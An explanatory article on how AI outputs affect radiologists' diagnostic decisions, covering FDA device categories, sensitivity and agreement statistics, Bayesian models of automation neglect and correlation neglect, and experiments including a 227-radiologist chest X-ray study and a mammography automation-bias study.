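# How AI suggestions change radiologists' decisions, and how to predict when radiologists will disagree with AI

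## How radiologists work with AI, and how disagreement is defined

Radiologists are physicians with specialist training in diagnosing disease from images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A radiologist interprets each scan and signs a report for the doctor who ordered it. Software that analyses the same images has been on the market since the late 1990s, and much more of it has arrived since about 2018. It may show the radiologist a yes/no flag, a probability, a marked region or a draft report, all of which are called AI output. The radiologist normally still makes the decision, and hospitals rely on the radiologist to catch the software's mistakes. Whether radiologists catch them depends on what they do when their own reading differs from the AI output.

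### One scan, from the machine to the signed report

When a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, a technologist may take a chest X-ray. The image joins a list of unread scans in the hospital's picture archive (PACS), the system that stores and displays them. A radiologist opens the image, checks what the referring doctor wants to know, compares it with earlier images, dictates findings and a conclusion, corrects the text and signs the report. AI can be used at several points in this process.

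AI can first enter a radiologist's work at the queue, where triage software analyses scans before anyone opens them and flags those that look urgent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises such products for a narrow role. Under the federal regulation (reproduced by FindLaw), the software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting, but does not mark a location on the original image or remove any case from the queue. One such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. It does not reorder the list, according to the product summary on Innolitics. The radiologist sees the flag and decides whether to open that scan next.

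Other software works during the read. The FDA defines computer-assisted detection (CADe) as software that marks, highlights or otherwise directs attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. DeepTek CXR Analyzer, a detection tool in Innolitics' database, highlights suspicious regions on a chest X-ray while the radiologist reads it. Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) also gives a likelihood of disease, a disease type, a severity or a recommended intervention. The FDA's example is an algorithm that marks lung nodules on CT and adds a probability of malignancy for each.

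The distinction between detection and diagnosis tools matters for disagreement because a radiologist can dismiss a mark at a glance, whereas a probability attached to a nodule they have already found requires them to judge it again. In April 2026 the FDA denied a petition from the manufacturer Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from premarket review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency refused to treat the two kinds of tool as interchangeable, because testing whether software finds lesions takes different methods from testing a score for a lesion the user has picked out.

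Software can also act as a second reader, which the radiologist consults after forming a first opinion. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives the example of QuantX, which the FDA authorised in 2017 for breast MRI and which displays a score for a lesion. (In screening programmes where two radiologists read every scan, "second reader" can also mean software that takes the place of one of them.)

In the newest use of AI in radiology, software drafts the report, and the radiologist edits and signs it. Opinions differed in early 2026 on how close this was to routine use. Knowable Magazine listed report drafting among the things AI tools already did, while René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Eadicicco, in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, that automatically filled reports were probably still a long way off. Harrison.ai has since announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives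 FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that its drafting software has received the designation, which brings priority review but not permission to sell. Disagreement with a draft is harder to score than disagreement with a flag because a draft may contain a dozen statements, several of them about what is absent, and a radiologist can keep nine and rewrite three.

For every type of tool, US rules assume a user who could do the work without it. The federal regulation *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) leaves diagnostic and patient-management decisions to the clinical user. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology, a professional association, asked for training that ensures the main users can interpret the images without relying on the device.

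### How many devices there are

Radiology accounts for about 76 percent of the AI-enabled medical devices on the FDA's public list, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a tally by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The list held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, which included decisions up to 29 June. A journal study summarised in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) found a similar share, with 1,094 radiology records among 1,430 up to the end of 2025. Authorisations have grown steeply, with IntuitionLabs counting 42 in all fields through 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone.

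The FDA builds the list behind these figures largely by searching its own authorisation summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. An entry shows that a product may be marketed, but not that any hospital uses it. Some products also don't give a verdict that a radiologist could reject. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common application was quantitative image analysis, which includes measuring things in the image. There is also little evidence that these devices benefit patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that developers or researchers had tested only 3 of 1,357 devices on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

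Researchers began to analyse medical images by computer in the 1960s, and in 1998, as RAPS recounts, the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious regions on screening mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay extra for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms. The software was in general use years before there was good evidence of its effect on radiologists' decisions. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared results at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. With the software, radiologists recalled more healthy women and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, without a statistically significant gain in the share of cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy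 of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms and found the same detection rate, 4.1 cancers per 1,000, with and without the software. Current products use different methods, so neither result applies to them directly.

### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 scans

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist reads 1,000 scans without seeing any AI output, and the software analyses the same scans separately. Twenty of the patients have the disease according to the reference standard, which is the evidence taken as the truth about each case (a biopsy, later follow-up or an expert panel).

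| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the scan | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Only the radiologist flags it | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Only the AI flags it | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Neither flags it | 1 | 843 | 844 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a program flags. The AI flags 17 of the 20 diseased cases (85 percent), and the radiologist flags 16 (80 percent). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader or a program leaves unflagged. The AI leaves 882 of the 980 healthy cases unflagged (90 percent), and the radiologist leaves 931 (95 percent). So the AI finds one more diseased case than the radiologist but raises twice as many false alarms, 98 compared with 49.

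Predictive value starts from the result instead of the disease. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that really show disease. For the AI that is 17 of 115, about 15 percent, so roughly six of every seven flags are wrong even though the software detects 85 percent of disease. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that are truly healthy, is 882 of 885, or 99.7 percent. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, both change with prevalence *p*, the share of patients who have the disease, even when the software performs exactly as before:

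positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

At 2 percent prevalence, this gives the 15 percent positive predictive value above. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the same software would produce 170 correct flags and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 68 percent. A radiologist who learned to trust the software's flags in that clinic would trust them far too much in a screening programme.

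For software that shows a probability, calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the AI displayed "15 percent" on each of its 115 flagged scans, it would be well calibrated on that group, because 17 of them, about 15 percent, turn out to show disease. If it displayed "60 percent" on the same scans, its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but a radiologist who believed the number would expect 69 patients with disease instead of 17.

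### Why high agreement can mean little

The radiologist and the AI agree on 868 of the 1,000 scans, or about 87 percent. Both flag 24 of these, and neither flags the other 844. A high agreement rate doesn't show that an AI is good at finding disease. A program that never flagged anything would agree with this radiologist on 935 scans, or 93.5 percent, and would miss every case.

This happens because disease is rare and most healthy scans look healthy to both, so nearly all the agreement comes from scans on which there was little to disagree about. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement to expect if each party handed out its flags at random. The radiologist flags 6.5 percent of scans and the AI 11.5 percent. Random flagging at those rates would produce agreement on

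0.065 × 0.115 + 0.935 × 0.885 ≈ 0.835,

or 83.5 percent of scans. Kappa is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible, (0.868 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835), which is about 0.20 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A cruder check gives the same impression: of the 156 scans that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 24.

### Disagreement, override and error

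The 132 scans on which the two differ are cases of independent disagreement, meaning that the AI output differs from a judgment the radiologist made without seeing it. An override is a final decision that contradicts an AI output the radiologist could see. Suppose the radiologist now looks at the AI output for those 132 scans and changes 80 readings to match it. The hospital's records will show 52 overrides, and a manager who treats overrides as the only disagreements will conclude that the radiologist and the AI rarely differ. The AI was right on only 42 of the 132 scans, so at least 38 of the 80 changes replaced a correct reading with a wrong one.

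Error is a third matter, because it requires the reference standard. Sorting the same 1,000 scans by who was right gives four combinations:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 857 (agree) | 90 (disagree) |
| Radiologist wrong | 42 (disagree) | 11 (agree) |

The radiologist should keep their own reading in the upper right cell and accept the AI's in the lower left, but they can't tell from the screen which of the two cells a given disagreement belongs to. The lower right cell is worse in one respect, because a shared error produces no disagreement to notice. A hospital that carefully reviewed every disagreement would find 90 AI errors and 42 radiologist errors, but none of these 11 shared errors. Ten of them are false alarms, which further tests would probably correct. The eleventh is a patient whose disease both missed, and it may stay hidden until symptoms appear.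 If the radiologist and the AI erred independently, there would be five or six shared errors. There are 11 because a faint or ambiguous image can mislead both.

The reference standard is also often unavailable until later. In April 2026, the FDA rejected the claim that radiologists readily detect harmful changes in such software by looking at the images. Carey reports that the agency answered that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the radiologist's interpretation, the software's output and the true disease state agree until after a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a physician often needs a biopsy to know for certain whether a flag is true or false.

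When a radiologist and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong, as when the radiologist reports pneumonia, the AI reports a tumour and the patient has a blood clot. They can also give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both may call an X-ray abnormal, but the AI has marked the shadow of a rib and the radiologist has seen a nodule elsewhere. The disagreement rate therefore depends on whether a study compares their answers by scan, by finding or by location.

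### Reading order and misplaced trust

Independent disagreement can be observed only if the radiologist interprets the scan before seeing the AI output. In concurrent reading, the output is visible during the first interpretation, so the records can show overrides but not how often the radiologist would have disagreed unaided. In sequential reading, the radiologist commits to an interpretation before seeing the output and may then revise it. Sequential reading adds a step to every scan, but if the software stores both versions, a hospital can see who changed their mind and in which direction.

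Radiologists who see an AI's output can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or failing to look for such evidence. A radiologist might call a healthy scan abnormal because the AI flagged it, or overlook a visible bleed because there was no flag. Knowable Magazine calls the second case automation complacency. Automation neglect means giving an AI prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants, for instance after seeing the software make a silly mistake that no human would make. Later experiments measured automation bias by showing radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions, and hospital records of overrides provide rougher evidence of both errors.

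Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool known to be 95 percent accurate, someone should talk to that radiologist. If the tool's accuracy holds on those cases, at least four of the 99 accepted results are wrong. But accepting 95 results would not show that the radiologist had caught the tool's errors, because the radiologist could have rejected five correct results and accepted all five wrong ones.

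## How radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own reading

A radiologist who sees an AI's predicted probability for an X-ray must combine it with their own reading to reach a single judgment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the right answer if the radiologist knows how reliable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with their own. Radiologists don't do this calculation in practice, but researchers can compare their judgments with those the rule prescribes.

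### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 20 percent is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives this output for patients with the disease than for patients without it. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

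log-odds after seeing the AI = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio of the AI output)

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20 percent and then sees that the AI has flagged the scan. The AI flags 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of patients without it, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the radiologist's initial odds of 0.25 by 9 gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69 percent. With natural logarithms of these numbers, the multiplication becomes addition: −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81.

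A radiologist who gives the flag half the weight it deserves, which is automation neglect, adds 1.10 to the log odds instead of 2.20, gets −0.29, and reports a 43 percent probability of pneumonia. Giving the flag double weight, a form of automation bias, would raise the reported probability to 95 percent. If this radiologist recommends treatment whenever pneumonia is more likely than not, they would recommend it at full weight but not at half weight.

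### When both judgments come from the same image

The 69 percent answer assumes that, among patients with pneumonia, the AI is just as likely to flag scans that look clear to the radiologist as scans that look suspicious, and that the same is true among patients without pneumonia. This independence assumption is unlikely to hold when the AI and the radiologist are judging the same image.

Suppose the radiologist's 20 percent estimate came from a faint haze at the base of one lung, and the AI responds to haze too. Among scans with a haze like this one, the AI flags 90 percent of those with pneumonia but also 45 percent of those without. For this scan, the flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 9, and the correct probability of pneumonia is 33 percent. A radiologist who raises their estimate to 69 percent has counted the haze twice, once in their own reading and once through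 the AI's flag, a mistake called correlation neglect.

Overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's can even reverse the direction of the correct update. For example, if 15 percent of patients have a finding, an AI probability of 30 percent is, taken alone, evidence for it because it is twice the base rate. But a radiologist who has seen a dense shadow may already estimate the probability at 60 percent. If the AI gives scans with such a shadow scores as low as 30 percent twice as often when the finding is absent as when it is present, its output should lower the radiologist's estimate to 43 percent, but a radiologist who neglects the overlap will raise it.

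To measure both mistakes at once, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put two weights into the formula, following a model that David Grether published in 1980:

log-odds reported with the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

A perfect reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap, such as the 2 in the haze example. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias that it is larger. A reader with correlation neglect uses the wrong likelihood ratio, the 9, whatever the weights. (The authors call the general form of this error signal dependence neglect.)

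A radiologist whose only fault is automation neglect adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes this radiologist's decision, a reader who weighed the evidence perfectly would have made the same change, so on average the AI can only help. A radiologist with correlation neglect can adjust too far or in the wrong direction, and may make worse decisions than they would without the AI.

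### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to find out which of these mistakes they make. Teleradiology companies, which supply remote readers to US hospitals, provided 194 of the radiologists, and the other 33 were staff at Vinmec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 14 percent of the radiologists worked in the United States, and about 60 percent had used radiology AI before.

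The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. For each possible finding, they used a slider to give a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, an academic algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and displayed a probability for each finding it covered.

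The experiment varied two things, AI and clinical history, which gave four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray with AI probabilities
- the X-ray with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results)
- the X-ray with both

The main analysis covers airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality, the two broad findings with AI predictions. Airspace opacity is a whitened area of lung where fluid, pus or blood may have replaced air. Cardiomediastinal abnormality is an abnormal appearance of the heart or the centre of the chest.

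Radiologists differ a good deal in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's own readings across conditions, using three designs. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read scans from 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. The 33 Vinmec radiologists read scans from each of their 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. The other 35 read scans from 50 patients without the AI and then from the same 50 with it. In this last design, a second look at a scan might have helped even without AI, but the results were similar in all three groups.

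To set the reference standard, a panel of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, read every case with the clinical history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50 percent, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

The data are public as Collab-CXR, and other researchers have reused them. For example, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses them to choose between the AI, a radiologist and a radiologist assisted by the AI.

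### What the AI and the history changed

The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with the finding than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones scored 0.88, so the two together held more information than the AI's predictions alone.

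When the radiologists could see the AI's probability, the average distance between their answer and the AI's shrank by 18.3 percent, but their average distance from the panel's verdict did not change significantly. Seeing the clinical history reduced their distance from the panel's verdict by 4.0 percent, whether or not they also saw the AI's probability. Reading with the AI took about 4 percent longer.

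The comparison is somewhat biased towards the history, because the experts who set the reference standard had also read the histories but had not seen the AI's predictions. Still, the result fits how radiologists work, because they can use a cough and a fever to tell whether a white patch is infection, and this AI had no access to either.

The average effect of the AI was close to zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI's predicted probability of a finding was below 20 percent, radiologists who saw the prediction agreed with the panel more often than those who did not. When the probability was in the middle of the range, those who saw it did worse. Seeing a prediction could not make a perfect reader worse, because they would disregard it if it added nothing. Automation neglect alone, which means giving the AI too little weight, cannot explain this harm, because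 a reader who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction.

### Inferring the weights from stated probabilities

Estimating *b* and *d* required two readings of the same scan by the same radiologist, one with the AI and one without. The Vinmec group and the group that read everything twice supplied 11,420 such pairs. The reading without the AI gives the radiologist's own log-odds, and the reading with it gives the left-hand side of the formula.

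Nobody can directly observe how much a radiologist should update on the AI output, so the researchers estimated it. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's probabilities together. The correct update is the log-odds of that prediction minus the radiologist's own log-odds. This accounts for the overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's. A radiologist who neglects the overlap would instead update by the log-odds of the finding given the AI output alone, minus the log-odds of the finding's base rate.

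A radiologist may also read the same scan slightly differently on another day, with or without AI, and this noise would distort the weights. The researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same scan to isolate the stable part of each opinion. They then fitted three versions of the formula and compared how well each matched the data.

| How the radiologist is assumed to treat the AI | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on own reading (*d*) | Misfit (lower is better) |
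|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version with correlation neglect fits far better than the other two, which statistical tests reject. In all three versions, *b* is well below *d*, so the evidence for automation neglect does not depend on which version is right.

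With the best-fitting weights, the radiologist in the haze example would report 34 percent, close to the correct 33, because underweighting the AI happens to offset counting the haze twice. In the dense shadow example, the two mistakes don't offset each other, and with the same weights the radiologist would go from 60 percent up to 64, when the correct answer was 43. In the experiment too, when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although a perfect reader would have given lower ones.

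As a further check, the researchers compared the correct update for each reading with the update that ignores overlap. If the two point in opposite directions, correlation neglect should do harm. If they point in the same direction and the update that ignores overlap is smaller, the AI should help. In the remaining readings, the effect could be helpful or harmful.

| Predicted effect of the AI under correlation neglect | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the panel | Change for a perfect reader |
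|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Could go either way | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Harms | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Negative numbers are improvements, on a scale where probabilities run from 0 to 1. Weighted by their shares, the observed effects add up to about +0.002, which is why the average effect looked close to zero. The fitted formula correctly predicts the signs of these effects but not their sizes. In the top row it predicts an improvement of only 0.018, about a fifth of the one observed, so radiologists are doing something the formula doesn't capture.

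Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and those revisions made them more accurate. This rules out the strict version of one rival explanation, that radiologists fear missing a disease and so let the AI raise their probabilities but never lower them. Distrust is also unlikely to explain why they gave the AI little weight. Before starting, every participant had seen the algorithm's performance figures and 50 sample predictions, and at the end only 16 percent said they thought it was inaccurate.

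The estimates of *b* and *d* are less certain than the average effects. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment, but not this method of estimating and choosing between models. The method also assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in their own reading that overlaps with the AI's. If a radiologist noticed something in the image but didn't account for it in the probabilities they entered on the sliders, the correct update will be miscalculated.

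### When overlap alone makes AI harmful

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out in theory how much overlap it takes for an informative AI to make a person's decisions worse. They split the effect of assistance into two parts:

gain from AI assistance = value of the new information in the AI output − penalty for combining it wrongly

For a perfect reader the penalty is zero, so assistance can't do harm. For everyone else the result depends on which part is larger.

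In their model, evidence is a pool of equally good cues. The human and the AI each average some of the cues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. Suppose a radiologist uses ten cues in an image and an AI uses four, three of which the radiologist also uses, so λ is 0.75. If the expected squared error from a single cue is 1 and there is no prior information, the radiologist's error without the AI is 0.100. Ideal use of the AI's answer would reduce it to 0.097. Treating the AI as an independent source would raise it to 0.102, even though the AI has a cue that the radiologist lacks.

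It follows from their formulas that assistance harms such a reader when

τ_AI < (2λ − 1) × (τ_prior + τ_human)

where τ stands for precision, the inverse of the squared error. If half or less of the AI's evidence overlaps with the reader's, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the harm never occurs. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm and a sufficiently strong one can still help. In the example, an AI with eight cues, six of them shared, would bring the neglectful radiologist's error down to 0.093.

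Improving an AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap between the evidence it uses and the evidence the radiologist uses. Amin and colleagues show that if a better model extracts more cues from the same pool, the shared fraction stays about the same. Giving the AI a new kind of evidence could change that fraction. In chest radiology, a model trained on more X-rays may therefore become more accurate while its predictions still mostly reflect what the radiologist has already seen.

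The hypothetical reader double-counts evidence shared with the AI but otherwise gives the AI the full weight its accuracy justifies. The radiologists in the experiment gave it about a quarter of that weight. Underweighting the AI limits the harm from double counting but also loses much of the benefit when the AI adds new information.

### Who gains from the AI

In the experiment, 48 percent of the radiologists were more accurate on average with the AI than without it. A hospital that could identify these radiologists in advance might give the AI only to them. *Reporting Summary* (Rajpurkar, 2024) describes the sample for a follow-up study that looked for ways to identify them. The study used 140 of the 227 radiologists and all 15 findings with AI predictions. Of the 136 radiologists who answered a survey, 35 specialised in chest imaging and 73 had used AI tools before. Their experience ranged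 from 1 to 45 years.

The AI's effect varied widely between radiologists. On a scale of 0 to 100, the estimated change in error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. Unaided error ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so a difference of this size could noticeably change a radiologist's rank. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the estimates ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6.

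Radiologists' experience, chest specialisation and previous use of AI did not predict who gained from AI assistance, either separately or together. The group that a model using all three factors predicted would gain more improved by an average of 0.07 points, while the group predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. If the researchers had split the radiologists by their actual results, one half would have averaged a gain of 0.47 points and the other a loss of 0.36.

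This result rules out a near-perfect predictor, but a modest one is still possible. The 95 percent confidence interval for each group's gain runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. According to Rajpurkar, the researchers chose the original experiment's size to detect an average effect of the AI, not differences between kinds of radiologist.

The AI's accuracy on a given case predicted whether assistance would help better than anything about the radiologist did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by 17 points, although this group had only 371 readings. These were the AI's own mistakes, so the scans may also have been hard for the radiologists. Separating the effect of bad advice from that of a difficult image requires experiments with deliberately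 wrong advice. For an AI error of a given size, radiologists did better when the AI's probability was too low than when it was too high.

### How chance can make weaker readers seem to gain more

In a simple analysis of these data, weaker radiologists appear to gain most from AI, but mostly because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Each extra point of unaided error in that analysis went with about 0.36 points of extra gain, a highly significant result.

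Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points, and an AI has no effect on either. In the unaided test, one is unlucky and has an error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an error of 8. In the assisted test, both have an error of 10. The AI appears to have reduced the "weaker" radiologist's error by 2 points and increased the "stronger" one's by 2.

The error arises because the same measurement appears on both sides of the comparison. Gain is unaided error minus assisted error, so bad luck in the unaided test raises both measured error and measured gain. If the AI changed everyone's error by the same amount, the slope of gain against unaided error ought to be zero. Instead the analysis would produce

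slope = (variance due to chance) / (true variance between radiologists + variance due to chance)

If chance accounted for 30 percent of the spread in unaided scores, each additional point of unaided error would seem to add 0.3 points of gain.

Measuring skill on some patients and gain on others avoids this problem, because luck on one set cannot affect the measurement on the other. When the follow-up study did this, the relationship between skill and gain was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were generally still more accurate with it.

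The same caution applies to part of the main experiment. Agarwal and colleagues report that the AI helped when a radiologist had been unsure without it and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent. If they grouped readings by the same unaided answers they used as the baseline, some of this pattern could be chance, because a confident answer that happened to be right can only get worse. The losses at middling AI probabilities don't have this problem, since the AI's output for a scan is the same every time.

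### Accuracy and confidence together

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and found two traits that, taken together, are associated with larger gains from AI. The "ABCs" are ability, beliefs and calibration. They come from an earlier experiment, co-authored by Martin, in which members of the public judged from photographs whether people were over 21. There, less able participants gained more from AI, and among people of equal ability, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more.

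Martin measured each radiologist's ability as their accuracy, the share of their unaided yes/no judgments that agreed with the panel. Confidence was the average probability the radiologist gave to their own answer, so someone who gave a finding a 10 percent probability was 90 percent confident it was absent. Calibration was the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time has a gap of 5 points whether their average confidence is 95 percent or 85 percent. Martin measured these traits on patients other than the one whose gain he was predicting, to avoid regression to the mean.

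Average accuracy was 90.1 percent without the AI and 90.6 percent with it. (High accuracy is easy to reach because most of the 15 findings are absent in most patients.) On its own, lower ability was associated with a larger gain, but the result just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Calibration on its own did not predict the gain. When Martin put both into the same model, each standard deviation of lower ability was associated with 0.69 percentage points more gain, and each standard deviation of better calibration with 0.49 points more. Both results were significant.

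Studying accuracy and calibration separately obscures the effect of each, because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. The change in the estimates implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the two traits. Among these radiologists, the less accurate had more room to improve but were usually worse at judging when they needed help, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Martin did not preregister the analysis. The calibration result narrowly loses significance if every radiologist counts equally (*p* = 0.054), and it is also not significant under another common definition of calibration (*p* = 0.24). Overconfidence itself, the "beliefs" in the title, showed no clear relationship with gain (*p* = 0.12). In a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to resemble the follow-up study's sample, neither ability nor calibration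 was significant, although both estimates were in the same direction. The effects are also small. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration is associated with a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation in measured gain, which is too little to decide which radiologists should have the AI.

### From the experiment to the reading room

The participants read scans remotely and knew that the patients were historical cases, so a mistake could not hurt anyone or lead to a lawsuit. Most were paid per case, which rewards speed. Neither seems to have made them careless. Their accuracy was similar to that of the Stanford radiologists who first reported the same scans, and the unpaid Vinmec radiologists performed about as well as the rest. Offering a random subset a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of the AI. The experiment still could not reproduce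 everything about a live case. For example, none of these patients had earlier chest X-rays, so the radiologists could not compare the scans with older images as they usually would.

Radiologists don't normally state probabilities. They write "possible pneumonia" or "no acute disease", so someone who moves a slider to 30 percent may just mean "unlikely". Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis of the AI's effects after grouping the answers into six verbal categories, and again after correcting for each radiologist's tendency to overstate or understate probabilities. The pattern of gains and losses stayed the same, and it also appeared in the yes/no recommendations for treatment. The exact value of *b* is less certain to carry over to written reports, and it may differ for software that marks a location. This AI gave only numbers, so radiologists couldn't see whether it had responded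 to the haze they had already noticed or to something else.

The expert panel is the hardest limitation to test. Medical records could not have supplied the correct answer for every case, because most chest findings have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose scans already look suspicious. But if the AI detected a tumour that all five experts missed, its prediction would be counted as a false alarm, and a radiologist who dismissed it would be counted as correct. The researchers tried several other ways of building the yes/no standard. These agreed with the original on at least 88.9 percent of cases and left the results much the same, but they all rely on radiologists looking at the same images.

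CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate system would deserve more weight. It is unclear whether radiologists would give it more, or whether they improve with practice. Each participant studied 50 sample predictions and then read cases from 50 or 60 patients, far fewer than a radiologist would read in months of daily work with the same tool.

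## What happens when the AI suggestion is wrong

Researchers deliberately show radiologists wrong suggestions to separate the harm done by bad advice from the effect of a difficult image.

In the usual experiment, participants first read a few scans with only correct suggestions, which gives them reason to trust the software. The researchers then mix in wrong suggestions without telling them. Researchers often write the "AI" suggestions themselves instead of using real software, which lets them attach a wrong suggestion to a scan that isn't especially hard.

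The measured effect of a wrong suggestion depends on what it is compared with. Suppose radiologists get 50 percent of a set of scans right on their own, 80 percent with correct suggestions and 20 percent with wrong ones. Accuracy differs by 60 points between correct and wrong suggestions, but only 30 points are harm from the wrong suggestions, and the other 30 are the benefit of correct ones. Comparing wrong suggestions with no suggestions isolates the harm, but participants then have to read the same scans twice, usually some weeks apart.

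### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared wrong suggestions with correct ones by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Category 1 means a normal mammogram, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 one that is very likely cancer. The suggested categories, supposedly from an AI, were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

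| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were correct. But on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the least experienced group gave the correct category for two or three on average, and the most experienced group for five or six. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

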